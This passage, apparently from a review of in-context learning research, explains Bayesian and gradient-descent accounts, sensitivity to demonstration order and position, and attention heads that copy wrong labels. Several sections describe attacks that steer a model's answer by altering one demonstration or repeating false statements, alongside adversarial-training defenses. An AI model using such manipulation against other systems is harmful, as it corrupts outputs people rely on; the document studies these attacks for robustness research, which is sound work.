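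Suppose a model is given the results of 50 coin flips and predicts the next one. It then generates 25 more flips and predicts again. Averaged over many such continuations, the second prediction should equal the first, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts, the model is in effect using its own output as evidence about the coin.

Falck and colleagues tested whether Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models behave like Bayesian learners. When given 50 coin flips and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations became more common when the models generated 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on short texts about patients' symptoms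 and diagnoses. In some models, uncertainty shrank more slowly with extra data than it would for a Bayesian learner.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results are strong evidence against an exact version of the theory, but long continuations are a demanding test of an approximate version because, as they point out, small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step would do so in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step continuations. Falck and colleagues therefore used short continuations in most tests.

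The test also applies only to learners that treat examples as interchangeable. Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't require this, because its concepts are processes that generate text in order. A model could therefore use Bayesian inference about documents and still be sensitive to the order of its demonstrations. Falck and colleagues' test doesn't rule out this version of the theory, but this version doesn't predict the robustness to order that makes the ideal learner attractive.

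### Gradient descent inside the network

The second account comes from research on linear regression, where the task is to predict a number. In the simplest case, the learner must find a weight w such that w·x is close to y. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts w in the direction that reduces the average squared error. Starting from w = 0, a single step with learning rate η gives w = (η/N) Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for a query x is

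**ŷ = (η/N) · Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)**

An attention head can compute this sum if each xᵢ serves as a key and each yᵢ as a value. An ordinary head first passes the match scores through a softmax, but linear attention uses the raw scores. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one layer of linear attention can reproduce one step of gradient descent exactly, and that more layers can carry out more steps.

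With the demonstrations 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a learning rate of 0.2, the first step moves the weight w from 0 to 1, and the second moves it to 1.5. This weight exists only in the network's activations. For the query 3, the prediction is 3 after one layer and 4.5 after two, approaching the correct answer of 6.

To test whether training leads networks to do what the proof shows they can do, von Oswald and colleagues trained networks on random regression tasks with ten demonstrations each. A single trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, its weights matched those in the proof. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser for networks with softmax attention.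 The paper limits its conclusions to small transformers and simple regression problems.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that ordinary transformers can implement steps of gradient descent and of ridge regression. Ridge regression minimises squared error plus a penalty λw², which pulls w towards zero. With one input dimension, its solution is

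**w = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)**

For the two demonstrations above, w is 2 with no penalty and 1 with λ = 5. If the possible weights are normally distributed around zero and the labels contain normally distributed noise, setting λ to the noise variance divided by the weights' variance gives the Bayesian answer. The two accounts are therefore compatible, since gradient descent can compute that answer. Akyürek and colleagues found that which known algorithm best described a trained transformer depended on its depth, and that large transformers behaved like Bayesian learners.

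Researchers still disagree about which algorithm transformers use to learn in context. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers trained on regression use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope.

### Why one altered demonstration can control the answer

Least squares is known to be sensitive to outliers. If every input is 1, fitting w amounts to averaging the labels. If there are four labels, all equal to 2, changing one to −6 lowers the average from 2 to 0, and an attacker could raise the average to 100 by setting that label to 394. The median stays at 2 whatever value that label takes.

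Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, proved that an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer trained on regression output an exact target number by replacing a single demonstration. This works for practically any query and any target, and at every stage of training. The attacker can use an ordinary input and choose the label, or use any non-zero label and choose the input. The layer performs a step of gradient descent on squared error, which does not detect or exclude outliers.

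The ideal learner allowed for mistakes, so a wrong label could never count for more than ln 9 against the right rule. In the linear model, by contrast, a demonstration's influence grows without limit as its numbers get larger. Robustness to a wrong demonstration therefore requires a cap on how much any one demonstration can contribute.

Anwar and colleagues also attacked GPT-2-style transformers with softmax attention that they had trained on 20-dimensional regression with 40 examples per prompt. Changing the input of one demonstration was enough to bring the output close to the attacker's target, but attacks that changed only labels usually had to alter several. Longer prompts made the models more robust when the number of altered demonstrations was fixed, but not when their share of the prompt was fixed.

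### Adversarial training, depth and guarantees

Adversarial training, in which experimenters attack the model as it learns and train it to answer correctly anyway, can reduce these weaknesses. Anwar and colleagues found that training against three altered demonstrations substantially protected the model against seven. Adding a shorter period of adversarial training at the end worked about as well as using it from the start. Protecting against altered labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while protecting against altered inputs reduced it very little. Training against one kind of attack gave only modest protection against the other.

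Evidence is mixed on whether deeper models are more robust. Anwar and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from adding layers, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, found that depth helps. They studied demonstrations that are correct but misleading because each lies right next to the boundary between two classes and has the opposite label to the query. Their theory treats a trained linear transformer with L layers as L steps of gradient descent, starting from what the model learned in training. A model with more layers can take finer steps, which the misleading examples disturb less.

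Li and colleagues illustrate the effect with GPT-2 models, which complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball, the answer changes to "basketball". The change took 2 repetitions with the 12-layer model, 8 with the 24-layer model and 11 with the 36-layer model. The deeper models also have wider layers and more weights, so depth may not be the only cause. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, since an attacker who can choose any numbers is much harder to resist than one who can only repeat true statements.

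Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a guarantee for a different problem, in which the demonstrations are accurate but the tasks differ from those the model should expect. For one layer of linear attention, they derive a limit on the worst-case error:

**worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁·ρ·√(d/m) + C₂·ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N**

ρ measures how far the distribution of tasks has moved, d is the number of input dimensions, m is the width of an attention head, and N is the number of demonstrations. C₁ and C₂ do not depend on ρ, m or N. The shift a model can tolerate grows as √m, so heads four times as wide can tolerate twice the shift. The number of extra demonstrations needed to offset the shift grows as ρ². In simulations, the tolerated shift grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5.

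Zhang and colleagues checked their main derivations with the proof checker Lean, but they assume that a trained layer performs ridge regression exactly. This assumption is doubtful for a single layer, because ridge regression divides by a quantity that depends on the demonstrations, while one layer of linear attention can only apply a scaling fixed during training. The two give nearly the same result when there are many demonstrations with evenly spread inputs, so the guarantee is most plausible in that case.

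Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by flipping some of the labels in their demonstrations. They defined a model's safe radius as the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight demonstrations, the safe radius rose with model size, from 0.44 to 0.51 to 0.59, for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. But with four demonstrations, the 7-billion model did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. The paper gives the tested range as 0 to 0.5, so it is unclear how the figures above 0.5 were obtained.

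The measure is a poor guide to robustness. When more than half the labels in a two-label task are flipped, the demonstrations favour the flipped rule, so a model that stays accurate is relying on its prior. A model that scores below 70% with clean labels cannot have a positive safe radius, so the correlation of 0.90 that Zhang and colleagues report between clean accuracy and robustness partly follows from how robustness is defined.

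### Clean demonstrations and altered queries

An attacker may also alter only the query. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyzes adversarial training as a defense for a family of classification tasks with normally distributed inputs. It proves that a sufficiently deep linear transformer trained this way can learn a new task from clean demonstrations and approach the lowest error any classifier could achieve on altered queries. Ordinary training cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data.

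The difference lies in how the model weighs features. With average feature values μ and covariance Σ (which describes how much the features vary), the best ordinary classifier uses the weights Σ⁻¹μ. The best robust one uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the size of the attack. Suppose the first feature averages 1 with a variance of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.01, with the signs reversed for the other class. The ordinary weights are 1 and 10, so the classifier relies mostly on a feature that a tiny change could reverse. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.50 and 0.10. The table gives the accuracy of each in this invented case:

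| Classifier | Clean queries | Queries shifted by up to 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 92% | 1% |
| Robust weights | 85% | 69% |

Kumano proves that this kind of loss in clean accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. The robust model also needs more demonstrations to get equally close to its own optimum. These results cover only small changes to the query, and the theorem assumes that every demonstration is correct.

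### From linear models to language models

Even for regression, the linear theory doesn't fully describe standard transformers. If two models used the same algorithm, an attack designed for one should usually work on the other. Anwar and colleagues found that attacks derived from the gradient-descent formula made GPT-2-style models less accurate but did not make them give the answer the attacker intended. Attacks also transferred poorly between these models and least squares, and even between large transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. Models that give nearly the same answers on ordinary prompts can therefore respond very differently to adversarial ones.

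The gradient-descent account has much less direct support in language models than in small regression models. Training on ordinary text does not directly reward fitting a line to a list of numbers, and the circuit that Gao and Gao traced looks up labels instead of fitting a rule. The account may still apply to other tasks or larger models.

The theorem about a single altered demonstration does not transfer in its strongest form either. It assumes that labels or inputs can be arbitrarily large, and a prompt that allows only "positive" and "negative" has no equivalent of 394. Transformers also rescale their vectors, and softmax limits the total attention that a head can give. These limits cap a demonstration's influence, but the cap may be too high to prevent errors. A head can still give most of its attention to one demonstration that closely resembles the query, and if that demonstration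 has the wrong label, seven correct ones may not outweigh it.

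## How much the choice, order and position of demonstrations matter

Even when all demonstrations are correct and come from the same pool, a model's accuracy can depend on which ones the prompt includes, their order, and their position in the prompt. Estimates of how much these choices matter vary widely, partly because researchers have tested different models and measured different things.

### Measuring sensitivity to choice and order

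Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separate the two effects with a table of accuracies. Each row is a set of demonstrations, each column is an ordering, and aᵢⱼ is the model's accuracy with set i in ordering j. With M sets and P orderings, the two measures are

**order sensitivity = average over the M sets of the standard deviation of aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₚ**

**selection sensitivity = average over the P orderings of the standard deviation of a₁ⱼ, …, aₘⱼ**

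Order sensitivity is thus the typical spread within a row, and selection sensitivity is the typical spread within a column. Here is a small invented example:

| | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80% | 82% | 84% | 2 |
| Set B | 84% | 80% | 88% | 4 |
| Set C | 88% | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 4 | 2 | 4 | |

Order sensitivity is (2 + 4 + 4) / 3, or about 3.3 points, and selection sensitivity is also 3.3 points. However, the three sets have average accuracies of 82%, 84% and 84%, so no set is much better than the others. Most of the spread comes from particular combinations of set and ordering, such as set C doing best in the ordering where set A does worst. Both measures include this interaction, so the two will be similar whenever the interaction is large.

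Two sets of different examples have no obvious "same ordering," so Li and colleagues have to define one for the columns. They first sort every set in a standard way, by label and then alphabetically for classification tasks, and then apply the same rearrangement to each.

### Early results: tens of points from order alone

Two papers from 2021 found that a prompt could work or fail depending on the order of its demonstrations. One of them, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), tested every ordering of ten sets of four film reviews from SST-2 on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the demonstrations could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

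Much of this sensitivity came from the model's preference for labels that were common in the prompt and for labels near its end. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, it called nearly 90% of queries negative. In newer models, the brake heads described by Gao and Gao offset the preference for later labels, which may be one reason the effect has since become smaller.

A bias towards one label can greatly reduce accuracy even when the model can distinguish good reviews from bad ones. With one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, the model called far too many reviews positive. Raising the cut-off for "positive" from a probability of 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy. To estimate the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the query with a meaningless one such as "N/A". In one example the model gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% for the meaningless query,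 when an unbiased model would give 50%. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless query. If the model gave a review 55% for "positive" and 45% for "negative", the corrected scores would be 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.89 for "positive" and 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.18 for "negative", so the prediction would change to "negative".

*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orderings of four demonstrations with balanced labels on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. Some orderings gave more than 85% accuracy on SST-2 and others about 50%. With most of the failing prompts, the models predicted one label far too often, as Zhao and colleagues had found. Calibration raised accuracy considerably, but the spread between orderings remained large.

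Good orderings did not carry over from one model to another. One ordering gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-weight one. When Lu and colleagues ranked the 24 orderings by accuracy, the rankings for a smaller GPT-3 and the largest one had a correlation of only 0.05. The order of the labels alone, such as two positives before two negatives, predicted accuracy across models no better, so a simple rule such as "end with a positive example" would not have worked for all of them.

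Larger models were less sensitive to the prompt on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation across prompts was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and 0.6 for the 175-billion one. But the largest model still had a deviation of 7.3 points when classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where it averaged only 71.2%. These figures cover several sets of demonstrations as well as several orderings, so they do not isolate the effect of order. The largest model was tested on only two sets with 12 orderings each, because of the cost.

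### Two points on average in newer models

*Order Matters* tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights, plus GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model. For each of seven datasets, Li and colleagues used ten sets of demonstrations in ten orderings and scored every prompt on the same 500 questions. The prompts contained 8 to 28 demonstrations. Averaged over models and datasets, selection sensitivity was 2.25 percentage points and order sensitivity was 1.97.

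Li and colleagues emphasise that the two numbers are close, and conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection. That conclusion applies to examples drawn at random. Choosing demonstrations to resemble each query, as Mishra and colleagues did, changes much more than a random redraw does. The effect of selection was also 46% larger than that of order on two mathematics datasets, where the model had to write out an answer, compared with 9% larger in classification.

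If accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of ten orderings lie about three standard deviations apart. A standard deviation of two points therefore means a gap of about six points between the best and worst orderings, far below the 39 points that Zhao and colleagues reported for their most extreme case. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ and the prompts contain more demonstrations.

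Although order sensitivity averaged two points, it exceeded four in 13 of the 105 pairs of model and dataset. On DBPedia, where the model sorts descriptions into 14 categories, it was 0.5 points for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 and 8.8 points for the 8-billion-weight Llama. Larger models were often less sensitive to order. In the Qwen2.5 family, for example, order sensitivity fell from 2.2 points at 0.5 billion weights to 1.2 at 7 billion. But GPT-5 nano, a recent commercial model, still had an order sensitivity of 2.3 points overall and 6.1 on DBPedia.

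Some of this variation is chance. Suppose that for 100 of the 500 questions, each answer has an independent 50% chance of being correct whenever the prompt changes. Accuracy would then have a standard deviation of one percentage point, although no ordering would be better than any other.

A second experiment helps separate luck from real differences. Li and colleagues tried 128 orderings, picked the best one on a separate set of questions, and scored it on the test questions. They compared it with the average ordering and with the ordering that turned out best on the test itself:

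| Model and task | Average ordering | Picked in advance | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, DBPedia | 32.6% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, newspaper topics | 26.3% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 65.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% |

In the two classification tasks, almost all of the advantage carried over to new questions, so some orderings really were better. On GSM8K most of it disappeared, which suggests that the ordering that scored best did so largely by luck. Li and colleagues report that, on tasks with written answers, an ordering picked in advance reaches more than 95% of the best possible accuracy, but the average ordering in the last row already reaches 94.5% of it.

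Orderings also failed to transfer between datasets. Over nine models, GSM8K accuracy averaged 40.0% with random orderings, 43.9% with the best ordering for GSM8K, and 40.0% with the ordering that had worked best on MATH, a set of competition problems. Using the best GSM8K ordering on MATH did not help either. This is not very surprising, because each ordering was defined as a rearrangement of an alphabetical list, and there is little reason why putting the alphabetically fifth problem first should help with two unrelated sets of problems. Lu and colleagues' finding is more informative, because they gave different models exactly the same prompts.

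### Moving the whole block

Instruction-tuned models usually receive a system message, with standing instructions, followed by a user message with the request. Demonstrations can go in either. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, kept a block of five demonstrations unchanged and moved it between four positions, in ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. These are the average accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects:

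| Position of the demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 33.6% |
| Start of the system message | 68.9% |
| End of the system message | 69.5% |
| Start of the user message, before the question | 68.7% |
| End of the user message, after the question | 45.2% |

The three positions before the question gave nearly the same average, with no statistically significant differences. Putting the demonstrations after the question lowered the average by more than 20 points. One likely reason is that attention heads cannot attend to later tokens, so the model processes the question without access to the demonstrations. This order also puts a finished example, instead of the question, right before the model's reply.

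Cobbina and Zhou write in one passage of their introduction that moving the block of demonstrations changes accuracy by up to 20 points, and in another that it changes accuracy by up to 50. Their own results include a change larger than either figure. On MMLU, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Cohere model they tested fell from 94% to 5%, a drop of 89 points. The 20-point figure matches their example of the smallest Qwen model on AG News, a news-topic task, where accuracy fell from 76% with the demonstrations at the very start to 56% with them at the very end. The 50-point figure matches none of the differences on their four classification and multiple-choice benchmarks.

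That extreme case is poor evidence about the model's knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of 5% suggests that the model was mostly giving replies that the scoring script could not match to an option, or perhaps answering one of the demonstrations. The 94% is also suspicious, since the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached only 83% with the demonstrations in the same position. Format may also explain part of the low score without demonstrations, as Long and colleagues found for other tasks.

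Moving the demonstrations generally hurt accuracy less in larger models. On MMLU, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 81% with the demonstrations just before the question and 82% with them after it, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 57% to 23%. The best position also varied by model and task. On AG News, moving the demonstrations changed up to 45.5% of the smallest Qwen model's predictions, although its accuracy changed by at most 13 points relative to the usual position.

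### Hundreds of demonstrations

Earlier studies found that adding demonstrations makes their order matter less in classification, as one would expect if each demonstration has a small influence. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, reproduced this on tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests. They found the opposite on reasoning tasks, which were mathematics problems and questions about detective novels, using demonstrations that included a chain of thought, the written steps that lead to the answer. For each number of demonstrations, they put the same set into five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy, which grew as they added demonstrations.

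They repeated the test with a new set of demonstrations. These are the standard deviations in percentage points, where the last column is 128 demonstrations for number theory and 90 for geometry:

| Model and task | 16 | 32 | 64 | 90 or 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 1.58 |
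| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.58 | 8.08 | 6.42 | 6.29 |

Chung and colleagues conclude that the same trend persists, but only Qwen2.5-14B shows a steady rise, and Qwen3-14B shows none. The standard deviations are also rough estimates because each comes from five orderings. If the true value were one point, about one estimate in five would fall below 0.5 or above 1.4 by chance. The evidence that order still matters in long reasoning prompts is therefore stronger than the evidence that its effect grows.

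Their explanation is that a model learns a procedure from worked solutions, so an abrupt change of method between neighbouring examples disrupts that learning. They represented each demonstration as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and measured how sharply the path from one demonstration to the next turned. They then put the same demonstrations in two orders, one with a smooth path and one with sharp turns, keeping similar demonstrations close together in both. The smooth order scored higher in every comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 80.4% on geometry with 16 demonstrations in the smooth order and 72.7% in the abrupt one. Order can therefore matter even for a strong reasoning model, which is trained to reason at length before it answers.

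In this experiment, too, the gap between the two orders did not consistently grow with the number of demonstrations. Between 16 and 128 demonstrations, it shrank from 7.7 points to 0.6 for GPT-5.2 on geometry and from 6.1 to 0.9 for Qwen3-14B on number theory. It grew by less than three points in each of the other two combinations of model and task.

Sensitivity to order also depends on which demonstrations the prompt contains. Llama-3.1-8B was the least stable model in the table above, where the demonstrations used the dataset's own solutions. When Chung and colleagues used solutions the model had written, the deviation fell to between 0.7 and 1.6 points and average accuracy rose, even though all of those solutions ended in a wrong answer. They suggest that a model can more easily follow reasoning in its own style.

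### Changed answers and wrong answers

In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) counted changed answers instead of comparing accuracies. They tested 18 models that accept both text and images, putting the parts of each prompt into six orders and counting an item as a flip if the six answers were not all the same. The main audit reordered answer options, passages, documents and images. Even the most consistent model, Google's Gemini-Pro 3.1, flipped on 13.4% of items.

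Reordering the demonstrations for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and the smaller Gemini-Flash 3 flipped 0 to 0.5% of answers on 200 GSM8K problems, or at most one problem per model. On 156 programming tasks from HumanEval, it flipped 32% to 54%.

These percentages do not show that order makes the models' code wrong, because a programming task has many correct solutions. One program might add up a list with a loop and another with a built-in function, and a comparison of the code would count them as different answers. In a school mathematics problem, different solutions can end in the same correct number. Paruchuri and colleagues offer this explanation and treat the contrast as a diagnostic for two models, not a general result.

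The flip rate can be much higher than the share of tasks that fail in at least one order. Suppose a model solves 95% of the tasks in each of the six orders. It then fails 5% per order, so at most 6 × 5% = 30% of tasks can fail in at least one. If the flip rate were 54%, at least 24% of tasks would have received different programs that were all correct. Running HumanEval's tests on all six programs for each task would show how often a change of order breaks working code, which can't be determined from the flip rate alone.

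Some of the changes may not come from order, because Gemini can give different answers to an identical prompt even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. When Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the same order six times for a set of difficult medical questions, Gemini-Pro's answers flipped on 11% of items, compared with 20% when they changed the order of the evidence. They did not run this control for the demonstrations. Programs are long, which gives small random differences more chances to appear, so order could account for considerably less than the full 32% to 54%.

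The near-zero figure for mathematics is also limited because it comes from GSM8K, a set of school problems that current frontier models can solve without demonstrations, so reordering the demonstrations has little effect. The drop that Chung and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2 on harder geometry problems suggests that order can still matter in mathematics when a model has more to gain from its demonstrations.

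## Why a correct demonstration can hurt and one wrong one can mislead

Changing the content of demonstrations can reduce accuracy much more than reordering them, and the size of the drop depends surprisingly little on whether the labels are correct. Demonstrations that were all correct reduced one model's accuracy by a third, while random labels on a familiar task may reduce accuracy by only two or three points.

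### Correctness and usefulness

A demonstration is correct if its label fits its input. It is useful if the model makes fewer mistakes with it than without it. Qiu and colleagues define the two properties separately:

**demonstration i is correct if yᵢ = g(xᵢ)**

**usefulness of demonstration i = R(D without i) − R(D)**

Here g is the rule that gives the right label for every input, D is the whole set of demonstrations, and R is the error rate on a chosen set of queries. If a model gets 15% of restaurant queries wrong without the cold-soup review and 12% wrong with it, the review's usefulness is 3 percentage points. A negative value means the demonstration raises the error rate.

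A person can check whether a demonstration is correct by reading it alone, but its usefulness also depends on the model, the queries and the other demonstrations. The soup review may be very useful as the only negative example in a prompt and nearly useless as the fourth. A wrong demonstration can also be useful. A single mislabelled review apparently helped the smallest Gemma model Krishna Kumar tested identify the task.

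Measuring usefulness in this strict sense requires removing demonstrations one at a time, which experimenters seldom do. They usually replace some demonstrations with altered ones. They can then see whether the altered version is worse than the original, but they need a zero-shot score to see whether it is worse than using no demonstrations.

### One wrong example among eight

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu chose two tasks that their models could not do without demonstrations. In one of them, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which:

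```
8 ? 6 = 14
3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three of the demonstrations fit addition, but the experimenters corrupted the line with 7 and 2 so that it fits subtraction. The right answer to the query is 9, while subtraction gives 3. In the other task, made-up words stand for colours and objects. The model reads lines such as "zandolex vundelka means purple sheep" and then has to name the colour of a "zandolex frivenmox".

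The four models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Without demonstrations, they correctly answered 32% to 42% of the operator questions, close to guessing among three operators, and 3% to 8% of the made-up-word questions. With four correct demonstrations, they scored between 82% and 99%.

Corrupting one demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points in the worst case. The average combines prompts with four, six and eight demonstrations, so the drop for eight alone may be different. But accuracy fell even when seven of eight demonstrations were correct, where an ideal learner would hardly change its answer.

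The models were following the wrong example. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer matched the corrupted operator 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B. If the models had picked a wrong operator at random, the corrupted one would have accounted for at most half of these errors.

Every prompt included an instruction to think step by step, and the Qwen3 models also used their built-in thinking mode, so written reasoning did not prevent the failure. The limit on response length may have made the failure look worse. Jiao and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, and if a response contained no marked answer, their script could take the last number in it as the answer. A response that identified the contradiction and discussed it at length could therefore have been marked wrong because it was cut off before it reached an answer.

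### Two rules inside the network

Jiao and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what happens to the conflicting evidence. These simple classifiers read a network's internal vectors, and each learned to detect whether a particular operator occurred anywhere in the demonstrations. When one demonstration was corrupt, the probes detected both the right rule and the wrong one, most clearly in the early and middle layers.

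This is weaker evidence of an internal conflict than it seems. In a quarter of each probe's positive training prompts, only one of the four demonstrations contained the operator, so the probes were trained to detect exactly this case. They would also respond if the network encoded the mismatched demonstration's operator but didn't use it in its prediction.

The logit lens comes closer to showing how the network uses the information. It applies the model's final step to the residual stream after a middle layer, as if no layers remained. The prompt here asked for the name of the operation. Neither the correct operator nor the corrupted one had a noticeable probability until the late layers. In the latest layer shown for one model, the correct operator's probability fell from 53% with clean demonstrations to 39% with one corrupted demonstration, while the corrupted operator's rose from 0% to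 22%.

The correct rule was still more probable on average, but the corrupted rule got 36% of their combined probability, even though only one in four demonstrations supported it. A model that just counted demonstrations would have given it 25%, and one that treated mistakes as rare would have given it much less.

Jiao and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and described two groups:

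- **Vulnerability heads**, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to certain positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the demonstration there is corrupt. A head's score is its attention to a demonstration multiplied by the relative change in its output.
- **Susceptible heads**, mostly in the late layers, add directly to the probabilities of the two rules. A head's score is the amount by which its support for the right rule over the wrong one falls when one demonstration is corrupt.

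On this account, vulnerability heads give some positions too much influence, and susceptible heads then fail to resolve the conflict in favour of the majority. Ablation experiments give this some support. Removing eight of Llama-3.2-3B's vulnerability heads improved its accuracy on corrupted operator prompts by 11%, and removing five of Qwen3-0.6B's susceptible heads improved its accuracy by 10%. Removing random heads made every model slightly worse.

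The headline gain of "over 10%" is relative, so an accuracy of 50% would rise to about 55%. It is also the best result from 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads. The average gain over all 24 is about 4%, and Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. These heads contribute to the problem, but removing up to ten of them leaves most of it in place.

The late heads seem to have a fairly general role. In Qwen3-4B, ten of the top 20 susceptible heads were the same in both tasks, compared with four of the top 20 vulnerability heads. Ablating susceptible heads identified on the made-up words task improved accuracy on the operators task by 3.8% on average.

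### Heads that copy false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had already traced the effect of false demonstrations through the layers of older models. They used 14 text classification datasets and swapped the labels consistently within each prompt, as in the flipped-label experiments. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower when every label was wrong than when every label was right. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower with half the labels wrong.

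The logit lens, which reads a model's prediction from its intermediate layers, gave similar accuracy for correctly and wrongly labelled prompts in GPT-J's early layers. The two separated sharply at a "critical layer", around layer 13 or 14 of 28, after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. Reading the prediction after layer 16 instead of the final layer raised average accuracy on wrongly labelled prompts from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it on correctly labelled ones only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Halawi and colleagues call the late drop in accuracy overthinking, because the model does better on wrongly labelled prompts if it stops early.

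In GPT-J, removing only the attention heads in the late layers worked as well as removing those layers entirely, while removing only the feed-forward parts had little effect. This pattern was not clear in every model. In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing the late layers gained less than a point, and removing only their heads gained nothing.

Halawi and colleagues then searched for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier inputs from the query's class and make those labels more likely. They used a toy task about plants, sports and animals to pick the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. Ablating these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with only wrong labels on the 14 real datasets. When half the labels were wrong, ablating them closed only 15% of the gap.

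These heads work much like Gao and Gao's reader heads. They promote false labels because the prompt contains them, so despite their name they are not specific to falsehood. Removing them did little harm to performance on prompts with correct labels, probably because GPT-J could fall back on its prior for familiar tasks like sentiment. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B" in prompts with wrong labels, stopping early no longer beat chance. If a model can learn a task only from its demonstrations, removing such heads might well take away its ability to do the task along with its tendency to copy wrong labels.

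### When a prior protects the answer

Random labels barely reduced accuracy in Min and colleagues' experiments, yet one wrong demonstration can mislead a model about an operator. Differences between the tasks explain most of this apparent conflict. Min and colleagues mainly used tasks that a model could partly do from pre-training, so it could still use that knowledge when the labels were wrong. It had no such knowledge for the tasks Jiao and colleagues chose.

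In a hypothetical example, each of seven correct demonstrations adds 0.3 nats to the right answer's margin, and a wrong one in an influential position subtracts 2.5. If the model has no prior preference, the margin is 2.1 − 2.5 = −0.4, and it gives the wrong answer. If its prior already favours the right answer by 2.5 nats, the margin is 2.1, and it gives the right answer. The wrong demonstration shifts the margin equally in both cases but reduces accuracy only in the first.

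The errors also differ in kind. Randomly assigned labels support no particular rule, so their effects partly cancel. The line "7 ? 2 = 5", however, fits subtraction exactly, which all these models can already do well, so it gives them an alternative rule to follow.

However, a missing prior does not explain why one example would outweigh seven. For that to happen, a model has to give its demonstrations very unequal weight. The evidence suggests that these models do, because the same corruption did more damage in some positions than in others, even though every demonstration carried equally good evidence.

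Much stronger models also depend on their demonstrations when the prompt is their only source of information about a task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested three commercial models on networks of fruit words that they could learn about only from the prompt, with reasoning turned off or set to low. GPT-6.1-Terra's accuracy passed 80% with 32 demonstrations. The condition that made Jiao and colleagues' small models vulnerable can therefore also arise in recent models, though a model that learns better from 32 demonstrations may also be better at discounting a bad one.

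### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

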